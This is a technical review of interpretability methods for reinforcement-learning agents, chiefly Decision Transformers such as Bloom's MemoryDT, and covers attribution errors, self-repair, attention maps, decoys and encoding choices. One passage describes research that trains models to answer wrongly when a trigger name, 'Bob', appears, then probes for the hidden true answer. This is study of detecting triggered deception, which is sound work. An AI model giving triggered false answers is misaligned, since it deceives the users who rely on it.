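If transformers are easier to reverse-engineer because of the tools available for them, it matters whether those tools work on other architectures. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV, two language models that carry a compressed state from word to word instead of attending to every earlier word.

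They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size. Both had been trained on the same text, and the team fine-tuned both on the same chat data. The agent studies lack this kind of matching.

In the first test they steered the models by adding a vector, the average difference between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was about 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for the transformer, and the probability of some behaviours hardly changed in either model.

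The second test used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a small correction for each layer. As in transformers, its predictions of the next word improved steadily from layer to layer.

In the third, they trained the models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then checked whether a probe could still recover the right answer. They trained the probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, and a simpler probe scored 0.78 and 0.75. When the task was to flag questions with Bob as unusual, logistic regression did better on the transformer, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 on Mamba.

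These gaps are small and go in both directions, which suggests that the tools don't depend on attention. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens needs only residual blocks of a certain kind, which Mamba and RWKV have. But the DRC has no residual stream and the maze network has only stretches of one, so the residual stream may still be what helps. Paulo and colleagues also didn't try to trace any circuits.

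In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have adapted steering, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and ways of evaluating circuits to models such as Mamba and RWKV, "with varying success". They list as an open question how recurrent models store and update information in their state. They also say that transformer-style circuit analysis doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, but that the local reach of convolutions may produce more modular circuits, which fits the Sokoban results.

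### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained a Decision Transformer and an actor-critic network on the same task and then measured how well researchers can explain each. Bloom planned a similar comparison but published only the transformer part.

The closest published work, Pandev's *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares five agents on CoinRun. One is an ordinary PPO agent, another adds a reward for unfamiliar states, and a third adds both that reward and a four-layer transformer between its convolutional encoder and its actor and critic outputs. The second and third make the fairest pair because they differ mainly in the transformer. On a score for how cleanly points fall into clusters, where 1 is best, the transformer agent got 0.42 and its counterpart 0.39. Another agent, with a different curiosity reward and no transformer,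 got 0.46.

Pandev's study is too weak to support its conclusion that transformer policies are a promising route to interpretable agents. The clusters come from a separate network trained on the frames each agent saw, so they may reflect where an agent went in the game more than what its own network computes. The rest of the evidence is heat maps, which Atrey and colleagues showed to be unreliable as explanations. The agents trained for a million steps on only ten levels, far fewer than the number at which Hilton and colleagues began to find readable features. The transformer agent also learned online with a critic, so it isn't a Decision Transformer.

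A better-designed comparison would still need an agreed measure of interpretability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares policies written as decision trees with policies that are small neural networks. The trees are more interpretable when judged by how long it takes to compute an action, but the neural networks can score better than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by the size of the written-out policy. Hours of labour, share of behaviour explained and accuracy in predicting the effects of interventions could also rank transformers and actor-critic networks differently.

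### Why the bundles may still matter

A defender of the original claim can reply that these factors occur together in practice. A typical small Decision Transformer has separate tokens, a residual stream and software that already works, while a typical Procgen agent has pixel inputs, pooling and a final dense layer that mixes everything. If the question is which of the two will take less work to explain in the near future, it makes sense to compare them with all these differences included, regardless of which one matters most.

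That is a good reply for anyone who has to explain an existing agent, but it is weaker for someone about to train one, who can choose five layers instead of twelve, or 30,000 levels instead of 300, without changing the type of network. Default transformer designs also change. Many recent language models route each input through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Barez and colleagues note that when a researcher patches an activation in such a model, later layers may pick different experts, which makes the effect of the patch hard to separate from the effect of the new routing. An agent built on such a model would be a transformer but would lack the features that made Bloom's agent readable.

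## Whether the transformer tools still work in deeper agents

Joseph Bloom's one-layer agent was about the easiest case for direct logit attribution, because only the MLP came after the attention heads and he had removed the layer normalisation. In a network with several layers, much more of a component's effect can pass through later components, which direct logit attribution doesn't measure.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) puts this in causal terms. When a researcher replaces a component's output, the direct effect is the change in a logit if every other component keeps its original output, and the total effect is the change if later components recompute theirs. Ablation measures the total effect, while attribution approximates the direct effect. The two are equal for the last component of a network without normalisation but can differ for earlier components.

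Nearly all measurements of this drift come from language models. A Decision Transformer has the same parts, so the same faults can occur in it, but no study seems to have measured their size in these agents.

### Normalisation

Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its own size before each layer reads it, and again before they compute the logits. Leaving out learned constants, the preference for forward over right becomes

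$$\ell_F - \ell_R = \frac{d\cdot x}{\sigma(x)} = \sum_i \frac{d\cdot c_i}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds and $\sigma(x)$ is the size of the whole stream. The sum is still exact for the run that produced it. But every term now contains $\sigma$, which depends on all the components, so removing one of them rescales the rest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence for a head in the last layer. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scale before and after the ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

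$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

In a made-up example, the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. This makes the head look about 40% less important than its contribution of 0.5 would suggest, even though no later component responded to the removal.

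One study of the language model Pythia-160M ablated a late attention head on the 2% of words where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shrank the residual stream in 90.66% of cases, and replacing it with zeros shrank the stream in every case. Rescaling by layer normalization might explain an estimated 30% of the apparent compensation for lost heads.

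Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small over 1,000 passages. They compared the usual attribution, which holds LayerNorm's scale fixed, with the direct effect measured by subtracting the head's output and recomputing the scale. The average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

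They then replaced the changing divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, while training the model a little further. Afterwards the error was exactly zero, as the algebra requires. Across the GPT-2 models, this raised prediction loss on filtered text by only about 0.03 to 0.1. However, the altered models were overconfident, and the largest did very badly on a few unusual passages. Researchers who changed an agent this way would be explaining a slightly different agent. The change also didn't improve attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation to activation patching, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of that method's error.

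Normalisation is probably the mildest of the faults for someone studying a single move. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the scale is roughly the same for all heads at a given step, so their ranking stays the same but their scores change in size from step to step. A researcher could still compare two heads on the same move, but would need to check the scale before comparing one head's score when a ball is ahead with its score on an open path.

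### Later heads can erase what earlier ones write

Attribution treats a vector in the residual stream as if it stayed there until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is wrong. They studied a language model with four layers of eight heads each, and tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remained in a later state $a$ of the stream:

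$$PR(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all of $b$ remains and 0 if none does. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in roughly the opposite direction to the early head's output, and together they typically cancelled 90.7% of it.

To check the cause, the team removed the early head's output from the values that the six erasing heads copy, but left it in the residual stream for everything else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the later heads were reading the vector and writing its negative.

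In a model like this, attribution gives the early head and the erasing heads large scores with opposite signs. The total is correct, but anyone who looks only at the early head's score will overestimate its effect. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the choice between the two most likely next words.

Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which attribution gave the head a high score for favouring the word the model predicted, such as "bottom" rather than "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text didn't change its score, so it would have favoured "bottom" whatever the sentence was about. The same swap strongly affected other heads with high scores. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching. In an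 agent, that would mean choosing states that call for different moves, since a head that always favours "forward" looks useful whenever forward is right.

This is one head in one small model, and the team doesn't claim it is typical. But the model is only one layer deeper than Bloom's second agent, so the problem can arise even in small agents.

### Components that act through others

Attribution can also miss a component that matters because it adds little to the logits itself. For example, a head might write the information that the instruction was a key, which favours no particular move until a later MLP combines it with the positions of the objects. Attribution would give that head a score near zero. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring*, a learned linear correction could in principle fix the errors from rescaling and from later heads that amplify or cancel a write, but no linear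 method can recover a contribution that becomes relevant only after an MLP has transformed it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the resulting bias towards late layers in a language model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. Researchers ranking components by direct credit would therefore have focused on the later layers with little justification.

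Depth also weakens the step that traces a head's output to a particular token. In the one-layer agent, the vector at the return token contained the return and nothing else. After one layer of attention, each position holds a mixture. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, illustrate this with two positions that contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. If an earlier word makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, its share is

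$$10\cdot\tfrac12 + 4\cdot\tfrac14 = 6$$

even though neither position is that word's own. For an agent, "the head attended to the state at step 4" may therefore mean that it picked up something about step 1.

The method estimates the mixing layer by layer and traces credit back to the original inputs. On sentences where grammar settles which earlier words matter, such as the subject that decides between "has" and "have", it identified those words better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. A version that ignored the mixing did about equally well overall, but worse when the relevant word was far away, as it would be for an agent that has to remember an instruction. Because the mixing estimate is a linear approximation, it is better for choosing what to test than for settling the question.

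### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation avoids these problems because it measures the total effect, but it can understate a layer's contribution. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the layer's direct contribution would predict, even though removing a layer can also break whatever depends on it.

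"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two ways a language model compensates when a layer is removed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 increase its contribution, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Also, some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the word the model is about to predict, and they lower it less once a layer that favoured the word is gone. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

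A similar response could hide a head that helps the agent avoid balls. In the invented example with a ball ahead, removing head 1 would raise the preference for forward from −2 to +0.5 if the rest of the network did not compensate, and the agent would walk into the ball. If the network restored 70% of the change, the preference would rise only to −1.25, and the agent would still be about 3.5 times as likely to turn as to go forward. A researcher who saw it avoid the ball might conclude that head 1 was not involved.

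Rushing and Nanda found the same effect across several families of models when they removed single heads on ordinary text. The size of the effect varied from word to word for the same head, and removing a head with a positive contribution sometimes improved the prediction. They thought one mechanism was unlikely to explain the effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one does. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false and found, in each, one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activity in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much a later component $r$ supported the verdict. The result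 was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component works as a counterweight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The component contributes −1.5 in the normal model, opposing the verdict, and +0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two runs would think that a backup had switched on, when the component had just lost the signal it was opposing.

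Of the 81 later components tested that the neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the results at intermediate steps fairly well (out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The size of a component's slope correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how well its input weights lined up with the neuron's output.

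If this holds generally, compensation is much less of an obstacle, because a researcher could estimate it from the weights before removing anything. But the task was narrow, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. The weight measure also correlated about as strongly with a component's effect in the intact model, so it may not measure compensation specifically. They estimate that renormalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies examined different models, tasks and components.

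Bloom's one-layer agent had the opposite pattern, since removing head 0 also weakened the MLP's push in the same direction. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, that MLP was a relay. An agent with three or more layers could contain both relays and counterweights for the same head, and ablating that head alone would show only their net effect.

### MemoryDT

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes Bloom's second agent, MemoryDT, which is the obvious test. It has three layers with eight attention heads each, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a context of 26 tokens, which covers nine time steps. Bloom reluctantly kept layer normalisation because he needed it for performance. The preference between two actions now splits into 28 terms instead of four, and a head at the final position can draw on 26 tokens instead of two.

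The agent starts beside an instruction object, either a ball or a key, and walks along a corridor to a wall. There it must turn left or right to reach the matching object, and this turn is the only decision on the way that matters. The agent imitates a recurrent agent trained with PPO. With a high target return it goes to the matching object, and with a target return of 0 it goes to the other one.

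In one odd exception, the agent can't settle on a direction when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the target is about 0.9. If it always takes its most likely action, it turns right twice, sees the instruction again, turns right once more and collects the reward. With a target of 0 in the same position, it turns right, towards the ball, 88% of the time, so it seems to already have the information it goes back to look for.

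Bloom ran two activation patching experiments on this case. He scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each entry is a difference between two action logits. A score of 1 means that copying one internal value restored all of the original preference, and 0 means it restored none.

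In one experiment, he changed the instruction from a key to a ball. This moved the logit difference from −0.066, almost no preference, to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. Patching clearly showed that the information went straight from the state token for the starting position, the only one that shows the instruction, to the last state token, where the network predicts the move.

In the other, he changed the target return, which moved the difference from −0.066 to −5.096. The trace was confusing because patching the MLP in layer 1 restored 0.87 of the difference, but patching the next MLP restored none of it. Bloom thought he might have made a mistake. The labels may also be swapped, because he lists the undecided run as having a target of 0 but elsewhere links the indecision to a target near 0.9.

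The zero may not be surprising, because information in a residual network can bypass components. If each patch replaced only one component's output, the first MLP could have written the answer into the residual stream, where it could reach later components and the logits without passing through the next MLP. This is only a guess, but attribution for the first MLP, or patching the path from it to the logits, could test it.

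The input design also made the second experiment harder. In the one-layer agent, changing the target meant changing a single token. In MemoryDT, reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so the same target appears at all nine steps, and Bloom had to change every copy to keep the input realistic. This left the trace without a clean starting point. He called the repeated target one reason to consider other kinds of sequence model. The instruction appears in only one place, which is probably why that trace was easy to follow.

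He ended the post with "I don't understand this model, yet", and said most of the work had been studying the agent's behaviour, with no well-understood circuit so far. He had explained how one head avoids balls in a smaller model, but adding two layers and a longer context left him with only a few promising leads.

### Attention maps as evidence

MemoryDT's attention maps are easy to inspect but hard to draw conclusions from. When Bloom changed the target return from 0.9 to 0, state tokens in one head still attended to the starting observation, but all the later return and action tokens now attended to a single return token. He had theories about why but had not tested them.

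Language-model researchers have long argued about whether attention maps explain anything. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate. Early studies assumed that a word matters if the model attends to it. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the result. Kadem and Zheng conclude that maps are good for forming hypotheses, but only interventions can confirm them. They also warn that heads can duplicate each other. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

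*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test on an agent. The agent, VPT, has 250 million parameters and plays the block-building game Minecraft from the screen image. A convolutional network processes each frame, and a transformer with four attention layers of 16 heads combines the last 128 frames, about 6.4 seconds of play. VPT learned to predict actions from 70,000 hours of human play and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Its task, crafting a diamond pickaxe, takes 3 to 10 minutes when it succeeds, so the team wanted to know how it keeps track of where it is in the task.

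The attention maps showed that, across all heads, the agent always attended to the last three or four frames and to a few older key frames, such as a stone block it had just broken or a message announcing a new tool. The team suggests that the agent uses the key frames to tell which stage it has reached, but says this needs more evidence. The agent does need memory, since a version that could see only the current frame barely managed to chop one log, but this doesn't show that the key frames are the part it needs.

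One attention map reflected the network more than the game. A head in the second layer attended to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when the team showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so the pattern did not depend on an animation that repeats every four frames.

Intervening on attention heads affected the agent's behavior less than the attention maps had suggested. In earlier work, replacing each head's output with its average revealed one first-layer head that changed the logit for attacking, but the agent still completed tasks as well as before. Jucys and colleagues then zeroed each of the 8,192 attention output values separately on each of 300 frames. The same head had the most impact within its layer, but zeroing a single value made a meaningful difference only when the agent was already unsure whether to attack.

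They take this to be a fact about the agent, because they found almost the same pattern with log probabilities. The softmax probably explains at least part of it. For an action with probability $p$ and logit $\ell$,

$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{d\ell} = 1-p$$

At $p = 0.9999$, the raw probability and the log probability are both about 0.0001 below their maximums, so a sizeable change in the logit barely moves either. Both respond when the agent is unsure. They differ mainly when $p$ is near 0, where the log probability still changes but the raw probability hardly does, and the team's appendix shows some effect there. Measuring logits would have distinguished an agent that ignores the ablation from one whose output is saturated.

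The best-known finding in the study came from watching the agent play. Knowing that image networks often rely on the wrong cues, the team put a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and fenced him in with invisible blocks. VPT mistook him for a tree trunk and punched him to death in roughly 30% of episodes. The error probably comes from the convolutional front end. When the team visualised its fifth layer, they saw no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. If so, splitting the logits among attention heads can't explain the error, because it arose before the image reached the transformer.

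They could also steer the agent crudely. They took the difference between an internal layer's activity when the agent faced a tree and when it stood in an empty field, and added it at three times its size. Adding this vector made the agent punch the air, and subtracting it made the agent stop punching a tree in front of it. Both edits are evidence that the vector affects the agent's behavior, though adding it also made the agent lose abilities it had before. Blocking any attack to which the agent gave less than 99% probability saved the villager, but the agent then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

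Jucys and colleagues studied one trained copy of one agent, and they compare this to a biology lab with a single rat. Testing an agent also took more computation than testing a language model. A single run takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and because VPT samples its actions at random from its probabilities, the same situation can play out differently each time. They therefore compared action probabilities on recorded frames, which takes less computation but doesn't show what the agent would have gone on to do.

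### What better tools have added

Path patching addresses several of these objections. It changes only what one component receives from one other component, so a researcher can separate direct effects from indirect ones. Janiak and colleagues used this kind of test to check the erasing heads. But the number of paths grows quickly with depth. If each link from the input or a component to a later component or the logits counts as one path, Bloom's first agent has 9 paths and MemoryDT has 322. Separating the 26 token positions or the three kinds of input to a head would increase these counts.

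A computer can test 322 links quickly, so small agents are still a good place to try this. Working out what the surviving links do takes more effort. Bloom planned to validate his hypotheses about MemoryDT with path patching. The *DT-Circuits* toolkit now includes path patching, but no circuit found with the toolkit has been reported yet.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that a head or MLP may do several jobs at once. On transformer agents, they have so far produced labelled features for Tan and colleagues' bucket-sorting agent, but the study didn't test those features by editing them. Plain attribution is still worth using in deeper networks if someone checks its results, as was done with ablations in the digit-placing transformer.

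Networks other than transformers can also compensate for ablations. In the Sokoban network, where routes suppress one another, erasing the winning route should let another take over, so that ablation alone would understate the first route's importance, as with an attention head in a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues could identify the kernels responsible for the suppression and cut them. In a deep transformer, a researcher has to find the equivalent link first, and the attribution scores that made the one-layer agent easy to interpret may point to the wrong components.

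## How the encoding and the training data shape what is found

Training a Decision Transformer requires choosing how to encode the game as numbers and whose play to record. The effects of both choices can appear in an explanation of the network, where a reader could mistake them for something the network worked out during training. Joseph Bloom's two agents are the best examples.

### Object codes that act as quantities

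Minigrid, the library that Bloom's games come from, describes each square with three numbers, which stand for the object, its colour, and its state, such as whether a door is open. In his first agent, which dodges moving balls, Bloom passed these numbers straight into the linear map that makes the state token. The numbers are only labels, but a linear map treats them as amounts. Since a ball has code 6 and the goal has code 8, the object code for a ball contributes three quarters as much to the token as the code for a goal in the same square.

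For the square directly ahead, each unit of the object code adds about 0.27 to the preference for forward over right, and each unit of the colour code subtracts 0.742. The state code never matters, because the game has no doors. Joseph Bloom's rough calculation then gives four results:

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Effect on forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
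| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 = −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.48 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.74 = 1.42 |

The state token has almost no effect for balls, so head 1 handles them. Nearly all of the wall's effect comes from its colour. By the same arithmetic, a wall in the goal's colour would contribute about −0.20 instead of −3.17. For this square, the weights mostly detect a 5 in the colour slot, although Bloom described the token as a wall detector.

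Early versions of the agent dodged the balls but also stayed away from the goal. The encoding represented a ball as 6 and the goal as 8, so a weight that turned the agent away from a ball turned it away from the goal a third more strongly. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the final step of each recorded episode, when the recorded agent entered the goal or hit something. He thought a better encoding would make the fix unnecessary.

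The codes made it awkward, but not impossible, to distinguish balls from the goal. Let $a$ be the weight on the object code and $-b$ the weight on the colour code. The token turns the agent away from a ball when $6a - 2b < 0$ and draws it to the goal when $8a - b > 0$. Both conditions hold when $b$ is between three and eight times $a$, and the signs for walls and empty squares are then correct too. In Bloom's agent, $b$ is about 2.75 times $a$, just below this range. The distinction also depends on colours that never changed during training, which is one reason Bloom wanted later games to vary them.

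Bloom got mostly similar results with a cleaner encoding, so the encoding wasn't responsible for everything. But without the table of codes, anyone reading the first agent's weights would have struggled to explain why it treated a wall so differently from a ball.

### A vector for every object in every place

For MemoryDT, his three-layer agent, Bloom gave up the codes. The agent still sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares, but each square now has 20 yes-or-no entries, for things like "key", "ball" or "green". This makes $7 \times 7 \times 20 = 980$ possible facts, such as "key at (2,6)", and the network learns a separate vector of 256 numbers for each. The state token is the sum of the vectors for whatever is true at that step:

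$$o_t = \sum_{i,j,c} \mathbb{1}_{ijc}(t)\; w_{ijc}$$

Here $w_{ijc}$ is the learned vector for property $c$ at column $i$ and row $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{ijc}(t)$ is 1 if the property is present at step $t$ and 0 if not.

MemoryDT has to turn towards the target that matches its instruction object. If $A$ is $+1$ for a key and $-1$ for a ball, and $B$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the layout of the targets, then the correct turn depends on the product $AB$. No weighted sum of $A$ and $B$ always has the same sign as their product, so the token can hold $A$ and $B$ but not the correct turn in a form that a linear readout could use. Bloom chose this task and encoding partly for that reason.

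In October 2023 Bloom and Jay Bailey published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, which looks for structure among the 980 vectors. The vectors start with a length of about 0.32, and training lengthened some of them a lot, mostly those for keys, balls and other things that matter in the task. Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of the key and ball vectors and found clusters, one of which made sense only in terms of how the agent moves in the game. The agent always sits at the same place in its own view, so when it turns or walks, the same key appears in a different square of the patch. The instruction is at (2,6) from the start, at (0,5) after an early turn, and at (4,2) when the agent looks back from the end of the corridor. The vectors for a key in these squares had similar directions, and the vectors for a ball in the same squares pointed roughly the opposite way.

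To extract a single direction, Bloom and Bailey used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on only the key and ball vectors from the instruction squares. The first direction, which they called the instruction feature, accounted for about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls wherever they were. They couldn't interpret the second direction, and suspected that the method had failed there because it only looks for directions at right angles to one another. For the two targets, the same procedure gave one direction for the layout as seen from the start and another for the layout as seen from the end of the corridor.

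### Fooling the agent with decoys

If the network uses this feature, then objects in the wrong places should cause predictable errors. Suppose the real instruction is a key at (2,6). Adding balls at (0,5) and (4,2) to the first frame adds two vectors to the sum that point against the key's. If, to use invented numbers, the key contributes +1 along the instruction direction and each ball contributes −0.8, the total is −0.6, and the agent should act as if the instruction had been a ball.

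Bloom and Bailey tried this with the agent at the end of the corridor, where it had to choose left or right. They used the scale from Bloom's patching experiments, where 1 means that the decoys worked as well as really swapping the instruction. Two decoys scored at most 0.92, and mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. Bloom and Bailey confirmed that the decoys fell short because they didn't move the token as far along the instruction direction as a real swap did. In the invented example, a swap would give −1, and the decoys give only −0.6.

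They then changed the token directly, adding or removing only the instruction direction. The preference for left over right varied with the amount of that direction in the token, along nearly the same curve as with the decoys. Bloom and Bailey concluded that the feature entirely explains the decoys' effect, which is a fair reading of the plots. But they didn't report a useful control, which is to add a decoy in a square where the feature is weak and check that the preference barely changes.

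The predictions failed in several places.

- If the effects simply added up, one decoy should do about half the work of two. It did so in roughly half the cases, and in others it did almost nothing.
- Where the decoy stood sometimes mattered more than it should have. In one case with a target return of 0, a key at (0,5) alone achieved 0.43 of what both decoys did together, and a key at (4,2) alone achieved 0.03.
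- Reversing the feature failed to reverse the turn for one layout of the targets when the return-to-go (RTG) was 0.892, the most an ideal player can get.

The last failure probably comes more from what happens downstream of the feature than from the feature itself. The layout appears to be the one in which MemoryDT, when instructed to find a key, has no clear preference between turning left and right. If so, and if a ball instruction sends it right, switching between the instructions changes how strongly it prefers right but never makes it prefer left. Bloom and Bailey concluded that the network only approximates the product rule.

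The decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT with a different kind of MLP, trained on the same recordings. Two decoys did better there, sometimes exceeding a real swap, and the same lopsided result appeared for (0,5) and (4,2). This is good evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one training run. But both networks used the same encoding and the same data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feature depends on the encoding or the data.

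MemoryDT was easy to fool with decoys because its method was simple, adding up evidence about the instruction from many squares. Bloom and Bailey argued that a network that resisted the decoys would need a more complicated method and would be harder to explain. Their argument goes against some researchers' claim that networks which are easier to interpret are also harder to fool.

### How much of the clarity came from the designer

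Much of what made MemoryDT easier to interpret came from its input encoding. The maze network had to learn to find cheese in a picture, and Mini and colleagues had to look through 128 unlabelled channels to discover where it did so. MemoryDT receives "ball at (0,5)" directly as input. Bloom and Bailey acknowledged that this symbolic input skips the stage at which a convolutional network would first have to detect the ball, and they described the encoding as "intentionally linear". Because the state token is a plain sum, adding a decoy's vector changes the token exactly as putting the object on the board would. This equivalence is not guaranteed in experiments on a convolutional network.

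The earlier encoding would also have ruled out part of the result. With raw codes, a key and a ball of the same colour in the same square add the same vector to the token at different strengths. These contributions could never point in opposite directions, so the neat split between keys and balls couldn't have appeared in that form.

But the network learned the instruction feature during training, by grouping inputs according to what they meant for the task. Nothing in the input connects a key at (2,6) with a key at (4,2), since the network receives them as unrelated facts and gets no information about which squares are near each other. Broadly, the encoding gave the researchers labelled parts, and the network learned how to combine them. Bloom and Bailey didn't study how the later layers turn the feature into a move, so their account covers the part of the agent closest to the input, where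 the labels help most.

### Tokens for actions, and tokens without labels

A designer can also give each part of an action its own token. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, the 2024 work that found heads attending to the attack token, did this in ViZDoom, a first-person shooter in which the agent makes several choices at once, such as turning, moving and attacking. The ordinary Decision Transformer uses a small network to encode the combined action as one token, so any link between, say, turning and moving forms before the attention layers. With a token for each choice, the links have to form in the attention layers, where a researcher can look for them.

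However, each action token also contains information about the screen, because the method joins the action to the vector for the current image before making the token. A head that attends to the attack token may therefore be using that visual information. The researchers also trained a version without the image. In a game of navigating connected rooms, where the best score is 1, the results depended on how many past steps the transformer could attend to.

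| Action tokens | 30 past steps | 60 past steps |
|---|---|---|
| One for the combined action | Failed | 0.243 |
| One per choice | 0.747 | 0.960 |
| One per choice, mixed with the picture | 0.964 | 0.928 |

With the longer history, plain action tokens worked as well as mixed ones. Attention maps from the plain version would be easier to interpret, but the published maps come from the mixed version. In the other game, a corridor full of monsters, mixing in the picture still helped at 60 steps (14.88 against 12.28, out of 22), so a designer may have to give up some performance to use plain tokens.

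Many agents have no labelled parts. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) studies Elastic Decision Transformers, which adjust how much history they use before each action. These agents control simulated walking and running bodies whose state is a list of continuous readings, with no equivalent of "key at (2,6)". The paper compares an ordinary agent with two that also had to predict the output of a frozen random network, a technique for encouraging curiosity. It measures the overall shape of the state vectors (how widely they spread, how long they are and how much they point the same way) rather than looking for features.

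For each of four bodies, Guiducci and colleagues then reported the measure most strongly correlated with performance, and they offered these correlations as an explanation of why curiosity helps. The correlation was −0.950 for one walker and −0.907 for a four-legged body called Ant. But each correlation rests on only three points, since the published averages for the three agents reproduce all four figures. Three points with no underlying relationship would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.95, positive or negative, about one time in five, and choosing the best of three measures makes a strong result even more likely.

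Guiducci and colleagues repeated their measurements on agents trained with noisier data, which included an agent's early exploration. The same three-point calculation then gives about +0.42 for Ant instead of −0.907, while the walker's value stays close to its earlier one, at about −0.93. This kind of statistic is weak evidence of what the network computes, and for Ant even its sign depends on the training data.

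### Habits that come from the recordings

Bloom could not find a reason in the weights for his first agent's tendency to circle the grid clockwise. Both heads and the MLP contributed to it. When a reader asked about the agent's preference for one side, he suggested that the PPO agent that generated the training data had probably succeeded early by going clockwise, that training had reinforced the habit, and that clockwise routes had then dominated the data. If so, reading the transformer's weights more closely would only have shown how it reproduces the habit.

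The recordings also contributed to the first agent's trouble with low positive targets. Bloom had few episodes with low positive rewards because he saved whatever the PPO agent played while learning, which was quicker than collecting play at chosen skill levels. The reward shrinks with time, so a target of 0.3 requires the agent to reach the goal late. Bloom thought this was hard when the balls move at random. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent could surely time its arrival between the tenth and eighteenth steps. Bloom replied that so few examples gave only a weak training signal, and that training probably penalizes finishing at the wrong time far less than hitting a ball.

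MemoryDT didn't learn the link between the target and the time taken either. Unpublished results that Bloom and Bailey mention suggest that it sorts targets into a few separate ranges. If so, a researcher who studies how the network uses a target of 0.3 may be studying a value that hardly occurred in training and that the network doesn't treat differently from others in the same range.

### Two players in one set of recordings

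MemoryDT's recordings came from a recurrent convolutional network trained with PPO. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* describes how Bloom collected 24,000 episodes from it, a third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature $T$ divides the logits before they become probabilities:

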